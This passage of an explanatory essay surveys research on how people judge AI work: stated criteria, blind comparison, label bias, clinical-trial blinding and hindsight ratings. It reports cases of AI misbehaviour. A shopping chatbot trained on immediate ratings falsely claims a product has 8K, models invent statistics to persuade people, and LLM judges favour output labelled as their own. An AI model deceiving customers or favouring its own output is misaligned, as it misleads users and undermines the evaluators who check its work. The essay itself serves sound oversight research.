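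### Recording design decisions

The TiCoder functions were a few lines long, and the users knew what they wanted. But an agent that adds a feature to an existing system must make many choices that the request doesn't cover. Before the agent writes any code, a system called Aporia asks the programmer about these choices in yes-or-no questions, such as whether a conference website should hide reviewers' names from authors. Aporia adds each answer to a list that the programmer can edit, and turns it into tests. The agent then writes the code and runs the tests.

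*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) compares Aporia with Claude Code, an agent that typically writes out a plan for the programmer to approve. The study is more recent than TiCoder's and its tasks are closer to real work, but it is no larger. Fourteen programmers each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, and both systems used the same language model. One task was to control who could see which details of a submitted paper, and the other was to suggest suitable reviewers for it.

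Afterwards, without access to the code, participants described the rules they believed their program followed. The researchers split each description into single rules and compared them with the code. On average, the code contradicted 4.7% of the described rules with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. Participants described about 11 rules each, so they held roughly 0.5 false beliefs per person with Aporia and 1.25 with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let them open the PDF of the paper.

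A principal with such a belief might accept a program that fails its goal, but the researchers didn't ask participants to accept or reject anything, so the study doesn't measure false acceptances. It also has a confound like TiCoder's, because Aporia's agent had tests for each decision and its code may have followed people's intentions more closely as a result. That would have made their descriptions more accurate even if they understood and checked the code no better.

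Participants' behavior suggests they didn't check much more carefully. With both systems, they mostly tried out the website by hand. Eleven of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests. They rated the tests 3.3 out of 5 on average, though five people used them to work out what to check. They rated the list of decisions 4.4, and ten people said it helped them keep track of what they had decided. A short list in plain language may be more useful than formal tests that people rarely read closely.

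Aporia also prompted people to make decisions they would otherwise have left to the agent. They made about three times as many decisions as with Claude Code, and nine participants said the questions raised points they hadn't considered. But one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. An intention stated that way is the agent's suggestion, so checking the result against it does little to protect the user.

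The effect on confidence is hard to interpret. Participants rated their confidence before and after describing their program. The two ratings were strongly correlated among participants using Aporia (0.70), but not significantly correlated among those using Claude Code (0.26). Kasibatla and colleagues attribute the stability with Aporia to participants having already thought their decisions through. But participants' confidence could be stable even if they were wrong, and the researchers didn't report whether the more confident participants were more accurate. Seven people using Claude Code began to voice doubts when they had to describe their design, so describing a program can expose gaps even after the agent has finished.

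### Answers and forecasts instead of criteria

A judge can write down her own answer, rather than criteria, before she sees the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who made decisions with AI advice. In one design, people had to decide first and could revise after seeing the advice. Two others made them wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so choosing a design by user satisfaction would probably be a mistake.

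Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's protects against adopting the AI's answer without thinking, but it requires the judge to do the task herself. An owner who has an agent read 40 contracts won't read them all to check its work, but she could read three and write down her conclusions before opening the agent's list.

A well-known experiment suggests that writing down a forecast does little by itself to make the later judgment more accurate. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Beforehand, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The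 recorded times showed that tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The developers made a forecast, did the work and then concluded that the forecast had been right, although it was wrong. They couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they had nothing to check the forecast against. The forecast may also have pulled their later estimate toward it. METR had no group that skipped the forecast, so we can't tell from the experiment whether forecasting made judgment better or worse. Still, the researchers found the error because they had decided in advance what to measure.

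The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. In METR's February 2026 follow-up, the effect was much weaker among newly recruited developers than in the original group, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. METR warned that selection effects had distorted this result and called it "very weak evidence". The follow-up measured speed, so it doesn't show whether developers have become better at judging their own speed. *Vibe Coding* also describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had helped them, while automatic records showed a steep rise in the time they spent on code review.

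Stating an intention also does little good if nobody compares it with the result. The investors in Yang's experiment had asked for a cancellation, but most sent the suspension letter, apparently without checking it against their request.

### When people learn what they want by looking

The main objection to stating the outcome first is that people may not know what they want until they see it. Shankar and colleagues, who studied criteria drift, concluded that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. Five of the nine practitioners in the study reinterpreted criteria as they graded. The same five wanted to add criteria, but the tool didn't let them until they had finished and started again.

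Some of these changes resolved ambiguities that the practitioners hadn't noticed. The model's instructions for extracting names from tweets said not to extract hashtags, but some outputs turned "#Nike" into "Nike". One practitioner thought this broke the rule, while another thought it was exactly right. Both had accepted the written rule, and their disagreement became clear only when they saw an actual output. A third, who also had to reconsider the rule after seeing outputs, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs in front of them.

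This objection is strongest when a principal writes her criteria alone and in the abstract. TiCoder's question about `aa_bb_cc` exposes the same sort of ambiguity as the Nike example, but before the programmer has seen a finished program that she might be tempted to accept. Aporia's questions do something similar for larger tasks. A principal can also look at examples of other work first. One of the practitioners said after grading that the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria.

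People can't anticipate everything before they see a result, and some criteria they add later are clearly worth having. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* asked ten experts, five dietitians and five mathematics teachers, to write criteria for AI answers before and after seeing three outputs. Before seeing any, one dietitian required recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fiber. After reading an answer about weight loss, another added a rule against two diets that it recommended and she considered unsuitable. Without that rule, she would have judged later answers less accurately.

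Other additions seem to have come from the outputs' style. After one answer opened by saying that a product was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian required answers to say this right away. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting before seeing the outputs, but wrote 1.4 each on average afterwards. Their criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 on average to 0.6. The researchers recommend that experts write their criteria with only the task in view, then return to the outputs to look for errors and omissions. They didn't test whether this makes the scores more reliable.

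Clinical trial registries handle the same problem by keeping the earlier versions of each trial's plan, with their dates. Researchers may change a plan, for example when they discover that a measurement doesn't work, but readers can see what changed and whether the change came before or after the results.

The owner could do the same with a few lines of text. Suppose the agent's list omits a contract that renews monthly, so it fails under her written definition. She then decides that monthly renewals don't matter, because she can leave at any time. She writes down the new definition, the date and the reason, and records that the list fails under the original definition but passes under the revised one. She can then see that her acceptance depends on a rule she adopted after reading the list. The revision may well be right. To test it, she can ask whether she would apply it to a list from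 someone else, and then apply it to the next list she receives, for which she will have stated it in advance.

A record like this also makes it less tempting to stick to a bad criterion. One practitioner in Shankar and colleagues' study twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. This person could instead have changed the criterion, noted the change and regraded the earlier outputs. Shankar and colleagues suggest that such regrading could make grades more accurate and consistent, but they did not test it.

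Tools that hold people to their stated intentions need to allow for such changes. Three participants in the Aporia study had trouble changing direction partway through a task, which Kasibatla and colleagues call premature commitment. Aporia's agent also sometimes found flaws in its own tests but did not fix them, to avoid altering what the programmer had decided. The researchers propose that the agent instead ask the programmer a new question about the flaw, so that she can correct the test and the list of decisions includes her answer.

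## Does it help to hide who or what did the work?

Assessors in the hiring experiment committed to criteria in advance, but an employer can also hide the applicant's gender from them. Blind comparison similarly hides facts about who or what produced a finished piece of work, so the judge doesn't have to ignore them.

### What to hide

The producer's identity is the most obvious thing to hide. If the owner of the supplier contracts gets one list from an AI agent and another from her bookkeeper, she may excuse an omission by the bookkeeper that she would count as a failure by the agent, or the other way round.

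She may also hope that one list wins. If she has just paid for a year's use of the agent, she has a reason to prefer its list. Removing the word "AI" doesn't always prevent this bias. A developer comparing the old and new versions of its own model has to hide which version is new, since everyone already knows that both are AI.

Seeing other judges' scores can pull a judge toward the majority, and then several verdicts give little more information than one. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues guarded against this in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, which compared pairs of assessors who had judged the same patients. They excluded trials in which the two assessors could see each other's results. For most of the trials, the reviewers who rated weaknesses also worked from copies with the key results blanked out, so that they couldn't adjust their ratings to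 fit those results.

The judge can also put off reading the producer's own account of the work. If the agent's message says it went through all 40 contracts, the owner has a reason not to open any of them. If she judges the list before reading the message, she has to look for evidence in the contracts themselves. She should still read the message afterwards to check it for false claims. The experiments on source labels didn't test this kind of hiding, so the case for it rests on argument.

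### Running a blind comparison

A blind comparison of two pieces of work takes a few steps:

1. Give both producers the same brief, the same files and the same limits. If only the bookkeeper knows that monthly renewals count, the comparison will partly measure the difference in instructions.
2. Remove names, file names and signatures, and put both pieces into the same plain layout.
3. Have another person, or a short program, call the pieces A and B at random and keep the key.
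4. Judge both against criteria written beforehand. Record which is better and, separately, whether each one meets the goal, because the better of two lists may still omit a contract.
5. Before opening the key, guess who produced each piece.

*The human-authorship halo*, the study of literary style, randomized which side of the screen each text appeared on and the order of the comparisons. The instructions for the blind group did not mention AI. This matters because a judge who knows that one of two texts is by an AI may start looking for it.

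Removing a producer's name from the work doesn't remove habits that can identify the producer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to eliminate style by having ten language models each choose 20 story elements from the same 200 ready-made sentences rather than write their own. A simple program could still identify the model from its selection alone 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

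The guess in step 5 shows whether the blinding worked. With two producers, judges who can't tell them apart should guess right about half the time. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors*, a review, describes a pilot trial in which assessors guessed which group each participant was in. Their guesses tended to match the real groups, possibly because participants had accidentally given them clues. Many trials report less about their blinding. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that, of 18 trials of psychological treatments that relied on assessors' ratings, all reported that the assessors were blind, but five did not explain how they kept them blind.

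A judge can guess correctly even if no clue leaked. If the bookkeeper's list is better and the judge assumes that people do better work than AI, she will guess right from quality alone. Asking what she based her guess on helps to separate the two cases.

### Blind comparison of professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) used this method on professional work. Experts from the relevant industries compared a model's deliverable with a human professional's for the same task, without being told which was which. They rated 47.6% of the deliverables by Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, as good as or better than the human's. This result is from the launch in October 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

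The blinding was partial. The researchers removed model names from the file names but did not edit style or content, because that would have altered the work under test. They warn that experts may still have recognized some models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

Comparing AI work with a professional's deliverable has an advantage over comparing two AI answers, because a win or tie means that an expert thought the work at least matched what a professional would hand in. The better of two AI answers might be useless. But the professional's deliverable isn't a reference answer, since it could contain the same mistake as the AI's work, and the experts could overlook a mistake in either. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on aesthetics, such as document formatting. Clients care about this,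 but formatting can also make a wrong figure look trustworthy.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused the tasks and the blind comparison but replaced the human experts with an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The judge received the task, a scoring guide, the source files and two deliverables with their producers' identities hidden, and the researchers balanced the order in which the deliverables appeared. The judge's results aren't directly comparable with those of the human experts. When the researchers checked the judge against two other AI models, each pair gave the same verdict in 72.3% to 77.2% of cases. The three can't all be right when they disagree, and even full agreement wouldn't prove their verdicts correct.

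### What a label does to a preference

Researchers can measure the bias that blinding prevents by showing people the same work under different labels. *The human-authorship halo* used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways, and GPT-4's rewrites of the plain version in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which text better matched each style. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels.

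| Share of choices that went to the AI text | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Among people, the AI text lost about 7 points when it was labeled truthfully and gained about 6 when it was falsely labeled "human". Switching from true to swapped labels had an effect of 34.3 points on AI models, two and a half times the 13.7 points among people.

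The original labels named either Queneau and his translator or GPT-4, so readers may have been deferring to a famous author rather than to humans in general. The researchers repeated the experiment with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found the same pattern. But they used only AI judges in the repeat, so fame could still explain some of the effect on people.

These figures show that labels change preferences, but not that blind judges are more accurate. There is no reference answer for which text better captures a style, so the experiment couldn't test whether 55.3% is more correct than 47.8%. Blinding did make the choice depend on the text alone, which is useful if the question is about the text.

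Todasco and Cesare found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short fiction, and they also had no reference answer. Each reader saw one of two stories, both by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author line, and differences of this size could easily be chance. If the AI label had put readers off, ratings should have been higher with no author line than with the AI label.

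The readers had noticed the labels. They estimated that the story took 148 minutes to write under a human name and 6 minutes under the AI label, and the researchers had excluded 43 people who couldn't remember which author they had been given. But the study was too small to detect a slight penalty. Its readers also rated one story on its own, while the people judging Queneau chose between two texts with both labels visible. A label may matter more when it can break a tie, though neither experiment tested this.

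Chae and colleagues studied whether AI judges favor their own work. In blind ratings of the story selections, seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Much of this was deserved, since models that rated their own selections highly tended to get high ratings from the other judges too. The preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that each gave one of two neighboring scores at least 81% of the time.

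The judges' preference for their own selections came back when the researchers added labels. They told each judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", and the label was false half the time. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale, regardless of who had made them, and the difference was in the same direction for all ten judges.

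The researchers repeated the test with research proposals, which another model had first rewritten to make their style more uniform. Proposals labeled as the judge's own scored about 0.2 points higher overall on a ten-point scale but about 0.1 lower on feasibility, so the label didn't simply raise every score. Neither task had a reference answer, but anyone who uses a model to check its own output can easily avoid the label's effect by not mentioning in the prompt whose output it is.

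### Judgments that could be right or wrong

Only one of these label experiments could show whether labels make judgments less accurate. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of comments on news articles. Each person rated 32 comments, half of which contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. The comments came from a collection whose fallacy labels experts had validated, and those labels served as the reference answers. The researchers told people that the comments were by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or told them nothing. In fact, humans had written all of them with AI assistance.

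On a five-point scale, fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label and 3.35 with the "human" label. Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label, averaging 3.84. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was therefore about 1.4 points for people who saw no label, but only about half a point for people who believed a human had written the comments. The "human" label made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad. It also made them about three minutes quicker in a session of under half an hour, though the three-minute figure includes the group told that a human had written with AI assistance. People who saw the "human" label were no less confident than the other groups.

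This is the best evidence here that hiding the source can improve accuracy, but the improvement came entirely from removing a label that made the work look better than it was. Fallacious comments labeled as AI-written averaged 2.53, close to the 2.40 with no label. A principal who knows that an AI did the work, and has no human work to compare it with, might therefore gain little from hiding the source. The risk is greater when a colleague presents AI work as his own. Comments labeled "human with AI assistance" averaged 3.37 and fooled people as much as those labeled "human".

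The experiment has limits. People rated comments rather than accepting or rejecting them, so a false acceptance rate can't be calculated. Fallacies probably appear in fewer than half of ordinary comments. Even experts often disagree about which comments in this collection are fallacious, so some of the reference answers may be wrong.

Three AI models rated the same comments, and the labels barely affected their ratings. But labels had a large effect on AI judges of literary style, which could mean that labels matter less when a question has a definite answer. The results for people point the other way, since labels strongly affected their judgments of logic and had no reliable effect on their ratings of short fiction. The studies used different models, labels and tasks, and they don't yet support a rule about when labels will matter.

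### Doctors who know which patients had the treatment

Medical researchers have studied blinding for longer and on more consequential judgments. In a clinical trial, an outcome assessor decides, for example, whether a patient's wound has healed or whether a patient can walk better. The assessor may know who received the new treatment and may hope that it works. Some trials have a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients, which allows a direct comparison.

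Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients, in which the outcome was a yes-or-no judgment. For each trial they calculated the odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds of failure without it. An odds ratio below 1 means that the treatment seems to help. They did this once with the unblinded verdicts and once with the blinded ones, and compared the two:

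$$\text{ratio of odds ratios} = \frac{OR_{\text{unblinded}}}{OR_{\text{blinded}}}$$

On average across trials, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, for example, unblinded assessors would typically have found about 0.51, making the treatment look far more effective. This ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 in individual trials, so in some of them the unblinded assessors were less optimistic than the blinded ones.

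The number of failures that the assessors recorded shows where the bias came from:

| Failures recorded | Treated patients | Control patients |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded assessors | 649 | 686 |
| Unblinded assessors | 421 | 563 |

Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among treated patients and 18% fewer among control patients. Blinded assessors recorded 5% fewer failures among treated patients than among control patients, while unblinded assessors recorded 25% fewer. These figures are based on raw totals that ignore differences in group size.

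Blinded and unblinded assessors nevertheless agreed about 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the verdicts on about 3% of patients would have been enough to remove the bias. Someone checking a sample of the unblinded verdicts would find most of them reasonable and could easily miss that the doubtful ones tended to favor the treatment. A company comparing a new AI system with an old one could likewise miss its own bias if it favored the new one in a few close cases.

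The group has made the same comparison for other kinds of outcome. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013) covers 16 trials with 2,854 patients that used rating scales, such as scores for the severity of an illness, and reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 68%. The confidence interval runs from 14% to 230%, so the size of the exaggeration is very uncertain. For outcomes that measure the time until something happens, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives the group's estimate as a ratio of 0.73. An online summary of a newer review by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues gives a ratio of 0.71 across 66 trials with 9,451 patients.

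Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three reviews that compared assessors within the same trials, 83 trials in all, and got a ratio of 0.86. They also compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not. The only such comparison that adjusted for other differences between the trials found no exaggeration (1.04, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.22), though they rate this evidence as very uncertain. They describe the overall effect of blinding as modest. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that blinding assessors made no difference to estimates of drug harms (a ratio of 1.00, from 858 trials).

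Part of the disagreement may come from mixing different kinds of outcomes. Knowing who got the drug can hardly change a count of deaths, but hope can influence a judgment that a patient "seems better". *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01 in analyses that combined objective and subjective outcomes. In the 21 trials with yes-or-no judgments, the ratio was 0.55 for the most subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the link with subjectivity was not statistically significant. This explanation also doesn't account for the study of harms, which found no effect even on subjective outcomes.

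These comparisons don't measure accuracy directly, because the trials had no independent standard for checking either assessor's judgments. Some blinded assessors judged from photographs or videos, while the unblinded ones examined the patient and could see things a photograph doesn't show. None of the 21 trials was free of such complications. But a better view of the patient should help equally in both groups, so it doesn't easily explain why the unblinded assessors were more lenient toward treated patients. Most likely, blinding removed a real error, of uncertain size, from judgments that left room for opinion.

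### What people vote for when they can't see the name

Blind comparison is already routine for chatbots. On Chatbot Arena and similar sites, a user types a question, reads two answers from unnamed models and votes for one. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, and random placement can offset any preference for one side of the screen. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of 137,113 votes on a French site, the answer in the first position won 49.94% of the decisive votes.

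The answers themselves still differ in appearance. To measure how much this matters, researchers extend the formula that turns votes into rankings, called the Bradley-Terry model. *VisionArena* (2024), a study of votes on conversations about images, did this by adding a term for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)]}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $z_A$ and $z_B$ describe the style of their answers, such as the length and the number of headings. The weights $\gamma$ measure how strongly each feature is associated with winning. If voters didn't care about style, the weights would be close to zero.

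Votes were associated with an answer's formatting and length. On the French site, using one standard deviation more bold type went with 19.0% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the models and for other formatting. Between two otherwise equal answers, this would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, and adjusting for style narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-rated models under test from 365 rating points to 208.

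The effect on rankings varies. On the French site, adjusting for formatting significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models but left their order nearly the same (a correlation of 0.985). *VisionArena* found the largest effect on requests to describe an image, and suggests that voters may fall back on style when both descriptions are reasonable. This fits the label experiments, where a cue could decide the choice between two similar texts.

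These are correlations, and they partly reflect quality. A longer answer may contain something useful that the shorter one lacks, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, which *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes as an attempt to separate substance from style. This adjustment may also remove some credit for real quality. Without reference answers, nobody can tell from the votes how often the longer answer won because it was right.

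The owner can avoid part of the problem by copying both lists into the same plain table before she compares them. She doesn't need the original formatting to see which contracts renew and cancel them. When presentation is part of the goal, as with a brochure, the judge could score the content in plain text and the design separately.

### What stays inside the work

Plain formatting doesn't remove a persuasive argument or a false statement, and hiding the source of an invented number doesn't make it less convincing. The people who accepted wrong answers from a model trained on human approval were already judging blind. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues) reviews studies in which AI-written messages were often as persuasive as those written by humans. In one study, researchers instructed AI models to make up plausible statistics and use them in personalized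 debates, and the models changed people's minds more often than ordinary human arguments did.

Hiding the source may even make such work more convincing. Noels and colleagues also cite evidence that labeling political arguments as AI-generated can make them less persuasive. That effect is a bias when the argument is sound, but it protects the reader when the argument rests on invented facts. More generally, knowing who or what did the work can be useful. If the owner knows that this agent tends to skip files on long jobs, she should check its list more carefully than the bookkeeper's, which she can't do if she doesn't know which list is the agent's.

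She can get both benefits by judging the two lists blind and writing down her verdict on each before she opens the key. She then reads the agent's report and uses what she knows about each producer to decide how many contracts to open herself. She should change a verdict only because of something she finds in the contracts.

Having two lists also helps her even without blinding. If a contract appears on one list but not the other, one of the lists is wrong, and she knows which contract to open. But if the agent never opened the file and the bookkeeper overlooked the clause, both lists will omit the contract, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

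## Does it help to wait for the consequences, or to simulate them?

If both lists omit a contract, it will still renew, and when the supplier invoices the owner for another year, she will learn that neither list was complete. In a hindsight rating, she would judge the lists only after seeing consequences like this. By then the mistake has already cost her money, so some researchers simulate the consequences and show them to the judge beforehand.

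### A rating at delivery is a forecast

People usually rate advice before they have acted on it, so a high rating is a prediction that the advice will turn out well. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people also judge unfinished work by imagining how it will probably continue, and may prefer one of two attempts before either has achieved anything.

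With AI advice, much of the information behind the prediction comes from the AI. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who likes a chatbot's optimistic shopping advice and later regrets the purchase. The false claim that persuades her to buy also raises her rating. Training the chatbot on such ratings rewards it for raising customers' expectations, whether or not the products can meet them.

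Raters who are asked to think further ahead are still predicting the consequences. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters ranked pieces of personal advice first by what the advice seeker would most want at that moment, then by what would help them make progress, even if it was less comforting. Ranking the advice both ways keeps raters from mistaking comfort for help. But as the paper notes, both rankings are predictions, because nobody observed what happened to the people who asked.

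### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues express the difference in two formulas. Let $s$ be the state of the world, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution (a very sharp picture). Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after talking to the chatbot, and let $EU(s, z)$ be the benefit she can expect if the world is in state $s$ and she acts on $z$. Leaving out the symbols for time and for her preferences, the two values are

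$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\left[EU(s, z)\right].$$

The foresight value and the hindsight value both average the same benefit over possible states of the world, but they use different probabilities. The foresight value uses the customer's beliefs, $b$, which depend on $z$ and therefore on what the chatbot told her. The hindsight value uses the predictions, $P$, of a *world model*, a program that estimates what would really happen. The information the world model uses, $w$, can exclude the conversation.

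Suppose that an 8K television is worth 1 to the customer and one without 8K is worth −1. The chatbot tells her that a television has 8K, and she buys it, 90% sure that it does. The foresight value of her purchase is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chance of 8K is only 20% according to the world model, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A more emphatic chatbot might make her 99% sure, which would raise the foresight value to 0.98 and leave the hindsight value at −0.6.

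The conversation still affects the hindsight value through what the customer does. If the chatbot talks her into the wrong television, she ends up with it in the simulation too. But the chatbot can't change whether that television has 8K, so it gains nothing from raising her hopes and can only do better by leading her to a better purchase.

This argument holds only if the simulator has no access to the conversation. If the customer asks the same chatbot, in the same chat, how she will like the television, the answer may repeat the false claim. Even an independent simulation can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's errors do little harm in training because they don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for causing them. But the chatbot might still learn to steer customers toward products that the world model overrates.

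The simulation also has to run long enough. Suppose that consequences count less the later they come, by a factor $\gamma$ at each step, and that the benefit at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after $N$ steps misstates the difference in benefit between two AI systems by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}.$$

You can see a television's resolution as soon as you switch it on, but career advice may take years to prove good or bad. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and benefits between −1 and 1, stopping a simulation after 20 steps could cause an error as large as 2.2, while stopping after 50 keeps the error below 0.1. These limits don't include errors in the simulation itself.

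### Training a shopping chatbot

Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on a chatbot for an online store. In each scenario, the store offers three products. The chatbot can see eight features of each, some marked "not specified", but the customer can't see any of these features. She needs one particular feature and may also want the lowest price.

In one scenario, the customer wants the cheapest 8K television. Option A costs $1,860 and has 8K, option B costs $1,010 and its resolution is not specified, and option C costs $1,438 and has 8K. The researchers score her result with a measure called utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the lowest price at which she could have got the feature, divided by the price she paid.

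| Purchase | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1,438 / 1,860 | 0.77 |
| Option B | Fails the requirement, if "not specified" counts as lacking 8K | −1 |
| Option C | 1,438 / 1,438 | 1 |
| Nothing | | 0 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that option B had 8K and was the cheapest, and she bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended option C.

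The chatbots were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged the service. For each kind of store, it compared the service of two chatbots 11,000 times. In one version of the training, it judged right after the customer's decision, and in the other, it judged after also receiving the simulated outcome of the purchase.

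Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility, much as approval rose without correctness in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues. With one training method, the Llama-2 chatbot trained on immediate ratings ended with average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and utility of −0.71. With hindsight ratings, the same method gave satisfaction of 0.41 and utility of 0.18. Utility was 0.12 when the chatbot's own small underlying model simulated the outcomes instead of the larger model. The less accurate simulator preserved most of the gain in utility, at least with simulated customers in a simple store.

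### The experiment with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the Llama-3 chatbot on people, one trained on immediate ratings and one on hindsight ratings. They recruited 200 participants for ten scenarios, so that ten people met each chatbot in each scenario. A session went as follows:

1. The participant saw three products with hidden features and a requirement, such as 8K resolution.
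2. She could ask about the required feature, ask about prices, or say that she was ready to decide. The chatbot's replies were written in advance.
3. She could ask about anything she had skipped, and then bought a product or left.
4. She rated her satisfaction from 1 to 5.
5. If she had bought something, she learned whether it met the requirement. If she hadn't, she learned nothing more.
6. She rated her satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to measure regret.

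| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally. But the one trained on immediate ratings left them with negative utility, so on average they would have been better off leaving the store without talking to it. They recognized this only after learning what they had bought.

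The experiment bears on whether later ratings are more accurate and on the separate question of whether training on them produces a better chatbot. Only the first question matters to a principal judging a finished piece of work, while a developer also cares about the second.

The evidence for the first claim is that the later ratings ranked the chatbots in the same order as utility did, while the earlier ratings did not. This result is partly built into the study's design, because utility depends mostly on whether the product had the required feature. The researchers told buyers whether it did before asking them to rate again, which in effect gave them the reference answer. Liang and colleagues also don't report how closely individual hindsight ratings followed utility, so the size of the improvement for a single purchase is unknown.

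Among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, immediate satisfaction correlated significantly with utility. Among users of the other chatbot, it did not (p = 0.47). Immediate ratings can therefore be informative when the AI is truthful, but the principal can't tell from her own satisfaction whether it has been.

The second claim has better support, since the difference in utility (0.43 against −0.16) comes from people who had no part in the training. The experiment didn't include the original, untrained chatbot, so it can't show whether hindsight training improved the chatbot or only avoided the damage that immediate ratings did. A separate test suggests some improvement. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the original model averaged 0.44 at avoiding invented information, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight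 ratings, although the training had covered only shopping.

### What the customer never finds out

The store was much simpler than most tasks people give to an AI. The chatbot's replies were scripted, so participants couldn't press it on a doubtful claim. They also had one clear requirement and could tell from a single fact whether the product met it. The owner's contract list also has one main requirement, but a market report has many, and a reader who sees one prediction fail may learn little about the rest.

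The training also used an AI model's verdicts in place of people's. To check these, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But with only ten scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority just 80% of the time would still match all ten in about one check out of nine.

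A bigger weakness is that hindsight ratings of this kind can expose false acceptances but not false rejections, because people who bought nothing learned nothing more. If a chatbot wrongly says that none of the televisions has 8K, the customer leaves, scores 0 and never finds out that she could have scored 1. Likewise, a principal who rejects good AI work and throws it away never sees its consequences, so she has no chance to discover her mistake.

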